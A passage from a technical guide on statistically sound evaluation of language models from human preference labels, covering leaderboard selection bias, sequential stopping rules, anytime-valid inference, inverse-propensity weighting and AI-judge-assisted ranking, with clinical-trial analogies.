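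LMArena points out that votes collected after a model's release dilute the bias. For companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it promised to mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. If the score pools old and new votes with equal weight, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. Ranking new models on the fresh votes alone would remove the bias.

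Fresh votes help only if the tested model is the one people can use. Meta first entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They added the released version to the site and revised their policies. The original policy was public, but it was not specific enough if a large company could misread it this badly.

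The researchers recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions each provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would make poor results harder to hide, much as a medical trial register, by recording that a trial exists, makes it harder for a company to hide the trial's failure. LMArena agreed to state its rules more clearly and mark retired models, but its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

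LMArena seems right that private testing adds far less than 100 points to a score based on thousands of votes. The researchers have the stronger case on disclosure, because readers can't correct for the selection unless they know how many versions a company tried. Publishing that number beside each score would let readers estimate the inflation without revealing any unreleased product.

### Planning for surprises

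Developers often collect feedback to find failures that nobody predicted, and a strict plan could hinder that search. If raters discover in round two that a model invents legal citations, the developer should investigate, even if the plan doesn't mention legal prompts.

ICH lets the protocol for an exploratory trial describe general principles for adapting the trial instead of an exact rule. It can be more lenient here because investigators will usually test the findings again in a separate trial. A developer can likewise search freely in exploratory rounds and test the findings in a confirmatory round.

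Suppose a developer compares a new model with the old one in 40 prompt categories. Even if the models are equally good in all of them, there is an 87% chance that at least one category will show a significant difference at the 5% level. If the new model appears worse at legal questions, collecting more labels in that category does little harm, but announcing the result would be a mistake until the new labels confirm it. A test on the new labels alone has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, however the developer came to suspect the category.

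The division protects nobody if the developer can repeat the confirmatory round in private. With three attempts and no true difference, the chance of at least one significant result is 14%. Registering each confirmatory round before it starts would reveal the failed attempts.

Exploratory rounds still need a sampling floor, so that staff do not sample only where they expect problems. The developer could also reserve some labels for following up surprises and keep those labels out of the main estimate. Reserving 1,000 of 10,000 labels widens the margin of error on a win rate near 50% from 0.98 to only 1.03 percentage points.

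A dangerous failure, such as harmful medical advice, may also appear during the confirmatory round. The developer should then stop and fix the model, even though this ruins the measurement. The repaired model is a new arm, so the round has to start over. ICH asks investigators who depart from their plan to explain why and discuss how the change could affect the results. A developer who publishes the second round should likewise report the interrupted one.

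## When to stop collecting

A developer may stop collecting because one model has won, because an option looks hopeless, or because more labels no longer improve training. Only declaring a winner is a hypothesis test, because the developer is claiming a difference that may not exist. Dropping an option is a decision about where to use the remaining labels, so it doesn't require proof that the option is worse. Ending collection for training depends on what the next batch would add and what it would cost. A developer who uses a significance test for all three decisions will keep hopeless options too long, and may stop training a model that is still improving because the gains are too small to be statistically significant.

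### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a developer plans to collect 10,000 direct comparisons between two checkpoints that are equally good. A single test at the 5% level after the last label has a 5% chance of finding a difference. If the developer instead tests after every 2,000 labels and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this increase for several types of outcome, including win-or-lose outcomes such as preference labels.

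The 14% figure is lower than the 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵) chance of at least one false alarm in five independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier labels and the results are therefore correlated. The first and second looks, for example, have a correlation of √(1/2), or 0.71. Allowing for these correlations, the chances that the first false alarm comes at looks one to five are 5.0%, 3.3%, 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.6%, which add up to 14.2%.

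The chance of a false alarm rises with each additional look at the data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise it to nearly 20%, and that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. A false alarm is eventually certain if there is no limit on the number of looks.

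Leaderboards add another problem because they compare many models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering the same 2,000 questions. They tested two standard ranking methods, each designed for a 5% error rate. With a single planned check of the standings, the methods produced a false statement in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. With 200 checks, the rates rose to 30% and 51%.

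### Stricter thresholds for planned looks

A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and requires stronger evidence at each to keep the overall Type I error rate at 5%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the three best-known sets of thresholds for five equally spaced looks. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires one below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last, which lets the overall error rate slightly exceed 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold is extremely strict at first and ends at about 0.04.

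For the two checkpoints, these thresholds translate into the win rate that one of them needs before the developer can stop and declare it better:

| Labels so far | No adjustment | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| 4,000 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| 6,000 | 51.3% | 51.6% | 52.1% | 51.7% |
| 8,000 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 51.3% |
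| 10,000 | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

In the O'Brien–Fleming column, the lead a checkpoint needs for collection to stop is about 204 wins at every look. A lead of that size is very strong evidence after 2,000 labels but only just convincing after 10,000.

If one checkpoint truly wins 52% of the time, Pocock's thresholds give the developer a 27% chance of declaring it better at the first look, compared with 0.3% for O'Brien–Fleming. But to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, the developer must plan for about 23% more labels with Pocock's method than with a single-look design, and only about 3% more with O'Brien–Fleming. O'Brien–Fleming is therefore better when the developer expects a close result and will probably use most of the budget, while Pocock's method suits a quick check for large differences.

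One study can use both a strict and a lenient threshold for stopping early. In the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the investigators planned to look at the data at 25%, 50% and 75% of enrolment. At the first look, evidence of harm had to reach a z-score of 2.37, but evidence of benefit had to reach 4.33. They accepted a less cautious threshold for harm because the trial was not meant to prove harm definitively. A developer could similarly require weaker evidence to stop for signs of unsafe answers than to stop for a better win rate.

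These thresholds assume equally spaced looks, but raters rarely deliver labels on schedule. Alpha-spending, named after the symbol for the Type I error rate, removes that requirement. The developer chooses in advance how much of the 5% may be used up by the time a fraction t of the labels has arrived. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two functions, devised by Lan and DeMets, that roughly reproduce the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds:

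$$\alpha_{\text{P}}(t)=0.05\,\log\bigl(1+(e-1)t\bigr), \qquad \alpha_{\text{OF}}(t)=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt t}\right)\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Halfway through, the first function has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the second only 0.6.

If only 1,700 of the 10,000 labels have arrived by the day of the first look, t is 0.17. The Pocock-type function allows 1.3 points by then, so the developer tests at p < 0.013 and calculates the later thresholds from what remains. The timing of a look may depend on holidays or slow raters but not on the results, so a developer who moves a look forward because the new checkpoint's result is nearly significant loses the guarantee. The method is already used outside medicine. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* applies both kinds of boundary to experiments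 that compare versions of a product.

### Why early winners look too good

These thresholds control how often the developer wrongly declares a difference, but not the accuracy of the reported win rate. The draft E20 guideline published by FDA explains that trials are more likely to stop for success when the data are extreme, which biases the usual estimate. In the example with a true win rate of 52%, the reported win rate averages 53.4% among comparisons that stop at Pocock's first look, so the apparent lead over 50% is 3.4 points instead of 2.

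Bassler, Briel and colleagues looked for this effect in real trials in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), comparing 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials that addressed the same questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials showed that a drug cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest for trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

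Other statisticians objected that the completed trials are not a neutral standard, because a trial that could have stopped early but did not had less impressive early results. In the checkpoint example, when the comparison continues past the first look, the first 2,000 labels give an average win rate of 51.5%, below the true 52%. Comparing 53.4% with 51.5% overstates the exaggeration, because part of the gap comes from 51.5% being too low. The average over all comparisons is correct.

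Given this objection, the effect is smaller, but it remains for a reader who sees only the announced winner. A developer who stops early should therefore treat the test as evidence that the new checkpoint is better, but should not report its win rate as if the sample size had been fixed.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Group-sequential designs still need a planned maximum and a schedule of looks that doesn't depend on the results. Neither fits a team with a live dashboard, where anyone can look at any time and suggest stopping. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that allow unlimited looks and stopping for any reason.

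The methods use an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each comparison, bets 10% of the current total at even odds that the new checkpoint will win. A win multiplies the total by 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. If the checkpoints are equally good, the game is fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the total after every label and declare the new checkpoint better as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of error. The running total is an e-process.

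The size of the stake affects the test's speed but not its validity. With a 10% stake, the total typically reaches $20 after about 600 comparisons if the new checkpoint wins 55% of the time. If it wins 52% of the time, that stake is too large and the total tends to shrink, even though the checkpoint is better. Khosravi and Huo avoid this by averaging the totals of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%.

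Developers can use the same kind of bet to build a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true win rate. The developer tests every possible win rate with a game that would be fair at that rate. Each interval consists of the rates that the bets so far have not ruled out.

The price is width. For win-or-lose labels, a standard 95% confidence sequence that is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval at about N labels has the margin

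$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{(1+1/x)\,\bigl(\log(1+x)+2\log 20\bigr)}{n}}, \qquad x=\frac{8n}{N},$$

after n labels. With N set to 10,000, the margin is 3.8 percentage points after 2,000 labels and 1.5 points after 10,000. A single planned look would give 2.2 and 0.98 points. To reach 0.98 points with a confidence sequence, the developer would need about 24,000 labels.

The extra width matters less when the models differ clearly. In another of Khosravi and Huo's simulations, with two tied pairs among six models, their method found an average of 12.8 of the 13 true differences after 2,000 questions, while the methods that allow only one look found 13.0. On six real benchmarks, the one-look methods were up to eight percentage points ahead after a quarter of the questions, but most of that advantage was gone by the halfway point. A developer who will look only once should use an ordinary interval, and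 one with a few scheduled looks should use a group-sequential design. The confidence sequence is worth the extra width when the looks can't be scheduled in advance.

Bad data can still mislead the method, even though it allows looking at the results at any time. Suppose coding prompts arrive first, and the new checkpoint wins 300 of the first 500 comparisons. It then loses 300 of the next 500, which are about other subjects. The checkpoints are tied overall, but the gambler with the 10% stake has more than $1,800 at the halfway point. Shuffling the prompts would prevent this false alarm.

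*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in simulations of methods that assume independent, similar questions. Those methods could also fail when several scores came from one conversation, and on real benchmarks they sometimes found a difference between a model and itself. Gao and colleagues propose grouping related scores into blocks and betting on each block's average. By analogy, a developer could treat all of one rater's labels as a block, because those labels share the rater's tastes.

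### Ranking models while votes arrive

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting approach to human preferences between models. Its method, SERPANT, maintains an e-process for each claim that one model beats another. It uses past results to choose the next comparison, as a tournament does, so that labels go to the pairs that are hardest and most important to separate. The guarantee still holds because each bet is fair whichever pair comes next, provided the pair is chosen before the vote.

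A developer comparing many models also has to allow for the number of claims. As Khosravi and Huo describe it, SERPANT divides the 5% error rate equally among all M(M − 1) possible claims about M models. Ten models give 90 possible claims, so the gambler must reach $1,800 (90 × $20) before the developer accepts a claim.

This correction requires relatively few extra comparisons because the gambler's money grows exponentially. If one model beats another 60% of the time and the gambler uses the best stake for that rate, reaching $20 takes about 150 comparisons and reaching $1,800 takes about 370, so a threshold 90 times higher needs only about two and a half times as many comparisons. Khosravi and Huo tested a more elaborate correction that uses the logical links among the claims. In simulations with six models answering shared questions, it detected about 7% more true differences than the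 equal division after 500 questions, and at most 3% more by 4,000.

SERPANT then infers some results without testing them. If A beats B and B beats C, it concludes that A beats C. This works only if preferences are consistent. In the earlier example, where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time but A and C are even, the conclusion would be false. A developer who expects such patterns can report only the pairs that the labels settled directly.

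The method's main practical attraction is that stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough can greatly reduce the amount of human labelling. The reduction depends on how large the gaps between models are. If one model wins only 51% of its comparisons with another, reaching $1,800 takes about 37,000 labels for that pair alone, so a developer also needs a rule for when to stop without a clear result.

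### Dropping an option as hopeless

Trial statisticians call this stopping for futility. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of whether telmisartan, a blood-pressure drug, reduces insulin resistance in people with HIV. The trial compared three doses with a control. When results were available for half of the planned maximum of 336 patients, the investigators dropped the two lower doses and continued with the highest.

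Dropping an option can make sense even when the evidence is far too weak to prove it inferior. In a leukaemia trial that Pallmann and colleagues also describe, the investigators used response-adaptive randomisation to compare a standard treatment with two new combinations. They dropped one combination after 24 patients, when its chance of being assigned had fallen to about 7%. None of the five patients who received it had a successful outcome, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. The trial ended after 34 patients, with 10 successes among 18 on the standard treatment and 3 among 11 on the other combination. The investigators had good reason to stop giving the new combinations to very ill people, but the data give only a rough idea of how much worse those combinations were.

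Under a common futility rule, the developer checks whether the option could still succeed. Suppose a new checkpoint has won 49% of the first 4,000 labels out of a planned 10,000, and needs 51.0% at the end for a significant result. It would then have to win 52.3% of the remaining 6,000. Even if its true win rate is 51.4%, which the full comparison would normally detect 80% of the time, its chance of reaching 52.3% is now about 8%. The developer could reasonably use those 6,000 labels elsewhere.

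A binding futility rule, which investigators may not overrule, permits a lower threshold for success, but the reduction can be tiny. Suppose the developer drops the new checkpoint if it trails after 5,000 labels. If the checkpoints are equally good, this rule has a 50% chance of saving half the planned labels. If the new one wins 51.4% of comparisons, the rule mistakenly drops it only 2.4% of the time. Making the rule binding would lower the required final z-score only from 1.960 to 1.955.

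A gain this small rarely justifies a binding rule. But if the rule is non-binding, somebody has to decide whether to follow it. Pallmann and colleagues note that in trials the steering committee makes this decision, while planned changes under a fixed rule need no further permission. A developer should likewise name the person who can override the rule.

### When more labels stop helping training

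When the labels are for training, the developer needs to know how much the next batch would improve the model. The developer can estimate this from a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labels. To make the curve, the developer holds out a random sample of comparisons, refits the reward model on increasing amounts of the remaining data, and measures how often it predicts the raters' choices in the held-out sample.

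Suppose the model's accuracy is 68.0% with 10,000 labels, 70.0% with 20,000 and 71.2% with 40,000. Each doubling adds 60% as much as the one before. If that pattern continues, another 40,000 labels will add about 0.7 points, the 80,000 after that will add about 0.4, and accuracy will never exceed about 73%. The developer can then compare the price of 40,000 labels with the value of 0.7 points. A ceiling well below 100% is normal, because raters often disagree with their own earlier choices.

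A significance test is a poor basis for deciding when to stop, because a real gain can be too small for it to detect. Suppose the held-out sample contains 2,000 comparisons, and the old and new reward models disagree on 10% of them. The difference in accuracy then has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so a true gain of 0.7 points would usually not be statistically significant. Detecting it half the time would take about 7,400 held-out comparisons. Accuracy may therefore look flat only because the sample is too small, and fitting a curve through several points is safer than comparing the last two.

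Accuracy on labels collected by an adaptive rule is a misleading measure of progress because the rule changes which comparisons are labelled. Suppose the rule selects near-ties and the reward model's predicted probabilities are accurate. In round one, the predicted favourite wins 60% of the time in the closest pairs the model can find, so the model is right on 60% of them. By round three, the model has improved and finds pairs that are split 55–45. Its accuracy on the newly chosen pairs falls to 55%, although it now predicts ordinary comparisons better. With a rule that favours large gaps, high accuracy on easy pairs could hide a lack of progress on hard ones.

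Weighting by the recorded sampling probabilities can in principle correct for how the rule selected pairs, but not for pairs it had no chance of choosing. A simpler approach is to reserve part of each round, perhaps 500 comparisons, for prompts and responses the developer selects at random. These should include new responses from the current policy, because a reward model can keep improving on last month's responses after it has stopped helping with new ones.

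The held-out comparisons should also test the policy, since a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Raters can compare how the policies trained on 20,000 and 40,000 labels respond to the same random prompts. If neither the reward model's accuracy nor the policy's win rate is rising, the developer has a reason to stop buying that kind of label, though labels on neglected kinds of prompt may still help.

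## Valid estimates from adaptively collected data

An ordinary 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It contains the true value about 95% of the time if the estimate's errors average zero and follow a normal distribution. Adaptive collection can violate both conditions, because random variation in the early labels affects how many labels each arm gets later.

### Why near ties cause trouble

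*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a milder version of the two-round design described earlier. The experimenter splits the first half of the observations equally between two arms, then gives 90% of the rest, instead of all of it, to whichever arm is ahead. Suppose a developer does this with 10,000 labels and two models that each win half of their comparisons with a baseline. The leader gets about 7,000 labels and the other model about 3,000. As before, the trailing model's pooled win rate is too low on average, here by 0.5 percentage points.

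The usual interval for the trailing model still contains the true win rate 95% of the time, but when it misses, it is nearly always too low. A developer who tests at the 2.5% level whether the trailing model wins less than half of its comparisons would get a false positive almost 5% of the time.

This design responds only to which model is ahead. Rules such as Thompson sampling also respond to the size of the lead, and ordinary confidence intervals can then miss the true value too often overall. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, traced this failure to ties between arms. If one arm is clearly best, its sampling probability settles at a predictable value as the rounds get larger, and the usual normal approximation works. If two arms tie, the probability depends on chance however large the rounds are. One run may end with a 90–10 split and another with the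 same setup may end with 40–60, so the estimate's distribution is a mixture of curves with different centres and widths. Exact ties are rare, but at any round size, a small enough gap between the arms causes the same problem.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Weighting each label by one over its sampling probability removes the bias. The estimated win rate of model A is

$$\hat p_A = \frac1T\sum_{t:\ A\text{ sampled}} \frac{y_t}{\pi_t(A)},$$

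where T is the total number of comparisons for all arms, $y_t$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\pi_t(A)$ is the probability of sampling A at comparison t. A label that had a 10% chance of going to A counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar comparisons that probably went elsewhere.

Suppose a model wins half the time. The developer compares it once, then compares it again with probability 80% after a win and 20% after a loss. The ordinary win rate averages 42.5%. If the second label is weighted by 1.25 after a win and by 5 after a loss, the estimate averages exactly 50%.

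However, individual estimates can be absurd. If the model loses and then wins, the weighted estimate is (0 + 5)/2, or 250%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of T gives a more sensible 83%, but brings back a small bias.

Augmented weighting reduces the noise without adding bias. Before each comparison, the developer predicts A's win rate, $m_t$, from the earlier data. The comparison then contributes

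$$m_t + \frac{y_t-m_t}{\pi_t(A)}$$

if it uses A, and just $m_t$ if it does not. The estimate is the average of these contributions. Even a poor prediction leaves it unbiased, and a good one makes it more precise. In the example, predicting 50% cuts the variance by a third.

Neither version guarantees a normal distribution. In the design with 10,000 labels, a model that falls behind gets few labels in the second half, and each has a weight of 10, so its estimate is much noisier than if it had taken the lead. Hadad and colleagues solve this by giving comparison t's contribution an extra weight $h_t$ and dividing by the sum of these weights:

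$$\hat p_A = \frac{\sum_t h_t \times \text{contribution}_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The simplest choice is $h_t=\sqrt{\pi_t(A)}$. A label that had a 10% chance of being collected then has a weight of about 3.2 instead of 10, and every comparison adds the same amount of variance to the numerator, regardless of which model was ahead.

| Estimate | Standard error if the model leads | Standard error if it trails |
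|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.60 points | 0.91 points |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Augmented weighting | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Augmented, with $h_t=\sqrt{\pi_t(A)}$ | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The last method has a small bias that disappears in large samples. Its standard error still varies by chance, but in large samples the estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error is approximately standard normal. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors is therefore a valid 95% confidence interval in large samples.

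Hadad and colleagues tested adaptive weighting in simulations with three arms and up to 100,000 observations. When the arms differed widely, the worst one received only about 50 observations, but the confidence intervals still had roughly the right coverage. The ordinary average often had a smaller squared error than the weighted estimate, so a developer could use the average to plan the next round and the weighted estimate to report intervals.

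The method assumes no drift and an end point chosen in advance. The sampling probability may shrink, but no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$ for some α below 1. If it shrinks to zero, the interval narrows more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$, in line with the theorem on vanishing sampling.

### Recording the sampling probabilities

Weighting works only if the developer selects comparisons at random and records each one's probability at the time. Suppose a rule gives a pair of models a 2% chance of selection on Monday, so its labels should have a weight of 50. By Friday the developer has refitted the scores, and the rule gives that pair a 20% chance. Anyone who reconstructs the probability from Friday's scores will give Monday's labels a weight of 5. The recorded probability also has to combine every step of the selection. If a rule picks a prompt category with probability 30% and then a pair within it with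 probability 10%, the probability to record is 3%.

If a rule always sends the highest-scoring pair to a rater, every other pair has no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct the estimates. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest two easy fixes, which are to turn the rule's scores into probabilities or to give every pair a minimum chance of selection. Estimating the missing probabilities from how often the rule chose each arm in the past is riskier because, as Hadad and colleagues note, it does not guarantee normally distributed estimates. Confidence sequences do not require sampling probabilities, but their intervals are wider.

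### Ranking ten models with help from an AI judge

Sargent and colleagues use inverse-propensity weighting to recover the Bradley–Terry scores that equal sampling of pairs would produce. If a sampling rule selects the pair A and B four times as often as any other pair, each label for that pair gets a quarter of the weight of any other label.

Their method, Prediction-Powered Ranking, also uses an AI judge, which can rate far more responses than people can. For the win rate of a single pair, the idea is

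$$\lambda\times\text{judge's average} + \text{weighted average of }(\text{human label}-\lambda\times\text{judge's prediction}).$$

The judge's average covers a large set of prompts that people haven't rated. The other term uses the human labels to correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge predicts that A wins 62% of the time on the unrated prompts. On the prompts that people rated, it predicts 60%, but people choose A only 55% of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (55 − 60), or 57%. The method sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ will be near zero, so including the judge does no harm in large samples.

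Sargent and colleagues tested the method in the ten-model simulation described earlier, using the 10,000 simulated human comparisons and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge rated. The judge's score was the average of ten AI judges' scores. A reward model simulated the human rater. The response with the higher reward score won, unless the two scores were close, which counted as a tie and happened in about 27.5% of comparisons.

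They repeated the experiment 1,000 times under each of four sampling rules, all of which chose a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time. For each of the 45 score differences between two models, they counted how often a 90% interval contained the true value. The table shows the lowest of the 45 figures:

| Rule for the other 90% of comparisons | Human labels, unweighted | Human labels, weighted | Weighted, with the judge | Cut in squared error from adding the judge |
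|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: pairs among the five leading models | 40% | 88% | 88% | 36% |
| Near ties: pairs with similar scores | 50% | 87% | 88% | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 87% | 30% |
| A version of its 2025 rule, which favours leading models | 72% | 88% | 88% | 34% |

The weighted intervals probably perform as well as their figures suggest. With 1,000 repetitions, the observed rate for an interval that contains the true value 90% of the time varies by about one percentage point, so the lowest of 45 such rates would typically be about 88% by chance alone. The unweighted intervals did well only under the 2024 rule, which samples the pairs almost equally.

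The weights are still needed when an AI judge is added. An earlier method that combined the judge with human labels but assumed random sampling had a minimum interval coverage of 0% under the greedy rule. With both the weights and the judge, intervals for the scores were 19% narrower than with weighted human labels alone, roughly the improvement that 5,000 more human labels would bring. In the experiment on finding the best model, adding the judge raised the share of trials in which an adaptive rule certified the right model from 52% to 74%.

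These results come from simulated preferences. The simulated rater always makes the same choice between the same two responses, but people often do not. An AI judge may also agree more closely with a reward model than with people, which would make the judge look more useful than it is.

The method also assumes that prompts and preferences do not drift, and that the sampling probabilities eventually settle at values that do not depend on early luck. The greedy rule can violate the second assumption if the fifth and sixth models are tied, because which of them gets most of the comparisons then depends on luck.

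### Estimating within each round

Analysing each round separately, the remedy for drift described earlier, also deals with ties, because each round is an ordinary randomised experiment whatever results led to its sampling probabilities. Zhang and colleagues calculate a standardised difference between models A and B in each round r,

$$z_r = \frac{\text{A's win rate}-\text{B's win rate}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n_An_B}{n_A+n_B}},$$

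where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of labels for each model in that round and σ is the standard deviation of one label, about 0.5 for win rates near 50%. They then combine R rounds as

$$Z=\frac{z_1+\dots+z_R}{\sqrt R}.$$

If the models are equally good, each $z_r$ is approximately standard normal, whether the round's split was 50–50 or 90–10. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rounds' results also become independent as the rounds get larger, so Z is approximately standard normal too.

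Suppose A leads by 5 points in a round with 500 labels for each model, and by 3 points in a round with 900 labels for A and 100 for B. The standardised differences are 1.58 and 0.57, and Z is 1.52, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The matching estimate of A's lead is 4.2 points, with a standard error of 2.8. Weighting each round by its precision would reduce the standard error to 2.7. But the second round's precision depends on the first round's results, so the weights would too, which the method is designed to avoid.

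The method allows every model's win rate to rise or fall between rounds, provided the difference between A and B stays the same. If the difference changes, the developer can report an interval for each round. The size of a round must not depend on earlier results. Each round also needs enough labels for both models, so the method works best with a few large rounds.

Zhang and colleagues compared their batch-wise method with adaptive weighting in simulations with batches of 25. With fewer than about 300 observations in total, the batch-wise method controlled the Type I error rate more reliably. With 500 or more, adaptive weighting also controlled the error rate and detected real differences slightly more often. When outcomes drifted, only the batch-wise method kept its guarantee, and it could detect real differences much more often.

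### Combining tests across stages

Zhang and colleagues' statistic and the earlier rule that combined two rounds with fixed weights are both special cases of the combination tests that trial statisticians use. The fixed-weight rule is called the inverse-normal method because it turns each stage's p-value into a z-score and then combines the z-scores. Another option is to multiply the p-values. For a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, the product must be below 0.0038, so p-values of 0.06 and 0.05 would pass together, although neither would pass alone.

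Both methods stay valid when investigators change the allocation as well as the sample size between stages, as long as they keep the formula and the hypothesis. When there is no real difference, the second-stage p-value must also be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the first stage showed.

Choosing the leader after the first round requires one more correction. Suppose a developer compares four new models with the current one, and the best has a first-round p-value of 0.01. Multiplying by four to correct for the choice among four models gives 0.04. The second round tests only the chosen model, so its p-value doesn't need this correction. If that p-value is 0.03, combining it with the 0.04 by the inverse-normal method with equal weights gives a p-value of about 0.005.

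A combination test can also provide a median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to fall above or below the true difference. Robertson and colleagues describe how to compute one in their review of methods. In the earlier example with fixed weights, a model won 53% of 500 comparisons and then 52% of 2,000. The pooled win rate is 52.2%, and the median-unbiased estimate is 52.3%. Median-unbiased estimates can still be computed when investigators make changes that they did not fully specify in advance, whereas the mean-unbiased estimators in the review require fixed decision rules.

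### Subtracting the bias

If the rules are fixed, the developer can estimate the bias by simulation:

1. The developer calculates the ordinary estimates.
2. A computer repeats the whole collection thousands of times, including every adaptive decision, as though those estimates were the true win rates.
3. The developer subtracts the average error in the simulations from the original estimate.

Suppose the leading model has a pooled win rate of 56%, and in the simulations the leader's win rate is too high by 0.6 points on average. The corrected estimate is 55.4%. This probably understates the correction, because the original estimates exaggerate the leader's advantage and so make the choice look easier than it was. A more thorough version looks for the true rate $\tilde p$ that satisfies

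$$\tilde p = \text{ordinary estimate} - \text{bias}(\tilde p),$$

so that it calculates the bias at the corrected rate.

The right correction also depends on which bias the developer wants to remove. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. At the interim analysis, the extract's z-score was 2.54, just below the 2.80 needed to stop the trial early for efficacy. The trial continued, and at the end 29% of patients on the extract had relief, compared with 16% on placebo. For simplicity, the reanalysis ignores a change to the planned sample size.

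| Estimate | Difference between the groups | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate from all the data | 13.7 points | 5.4 |
| Corrected for the average bias over all possible trials | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| Unbiased among trials that continue | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Only patients from the second stage | 11.4 | 11.1 |

The first correction lowers the estimate to account for trials that stop early with exaggerated results. The second, conditional correction raises it because trials that continue had less impressive interim results. It would instead lower the estimate for a model chosen because it was winning.

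Because estimates can differ so much between estimators, Robertson and colleagues advise investigators to choose their main estimator before they see the results. Few trials correct the bias. Their search found corrected estimates in two of 22 trials with several arms and stages, and in none of 17 trials that used response-adaptive randomisation.

Methods for computing confidence intervals after a selection are still developing. *Confidence intervals and point estimates for treatment effects in adaptive enrichment designs* (Zhu, Titman and Wan, 2026) studies trials that select from two patient groups at an interim analysis. Its corrected interval contains every treatment effect that could plausibly have produced the data, given the selection. In simulations where the treatment harmed one group and the trial selected that group anyway, ordinary one-sided 97.5% intervals contained the true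 effect only 63% of the time, compared with 97% for the corrected intervals. When the trial selected both groups but their effects differed greatly, the corrected intervals for the overall effect were right only about 90% of the time, because the method assumed equal effects. By analogy, a developer who picks the prompt categories where a new model seems strongest needs a similar correction, and should not assume that the model's advantage is the same in all of them.

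### The cost of a fresh round

The simplest remedy is a confirmatory round. Because its labels were not used to choose the model, the ordinary win rate and confidence interval computed from them are valid even if the developer recorded no sampling probabilities in the earlier rounds.

Using only the fresh labels loses the precision that the earlier labels could have added. If a fraction f of the labels on the chosen model are fresh, the standard error is multiplied by $1/\sqrt f$. With 200 exploratory labels and 600 fresh ones, the margin of error is 4.0 points instead of 3.5. In the cannabis trial, the second stage held only about a fifth of the information, and relying on it alone doubled the standard error. Robertson and colleagues therefore do not recommend discarding the earlier patients' data. The estimator that is unbiased among continuing trials recovers some of the lost precision,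 but it requires a fixed stopping rule.

A fresh round also provides no information about models the developer has already dropped. If their win rates matter, the developer has to include them again or weight the earlier data.

### Does reward model training need correction?

Training a reward model on adaptively chosen labels also gives some comparisons too much influence. The developer could weight the training data to undo this, but a biased sample can produce a better model.

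Farquhar and colleagues studied a developer who has a pool of N unlabelled items and labels M of them, picking each at random with unequal probabilities. Ordinary inverse-propensity weights are wrong here, because each pick removes an item from the pool. Their corrected weight for the m-th pick is

$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability of picking that item at that step. If every remaining item is equally likely, all the weights are 1. With 1,000 picks from a pool of 10,000, a first item that was ten times as likely as average gets a weight of 0.19, and one that was half as likely gets 1.9.

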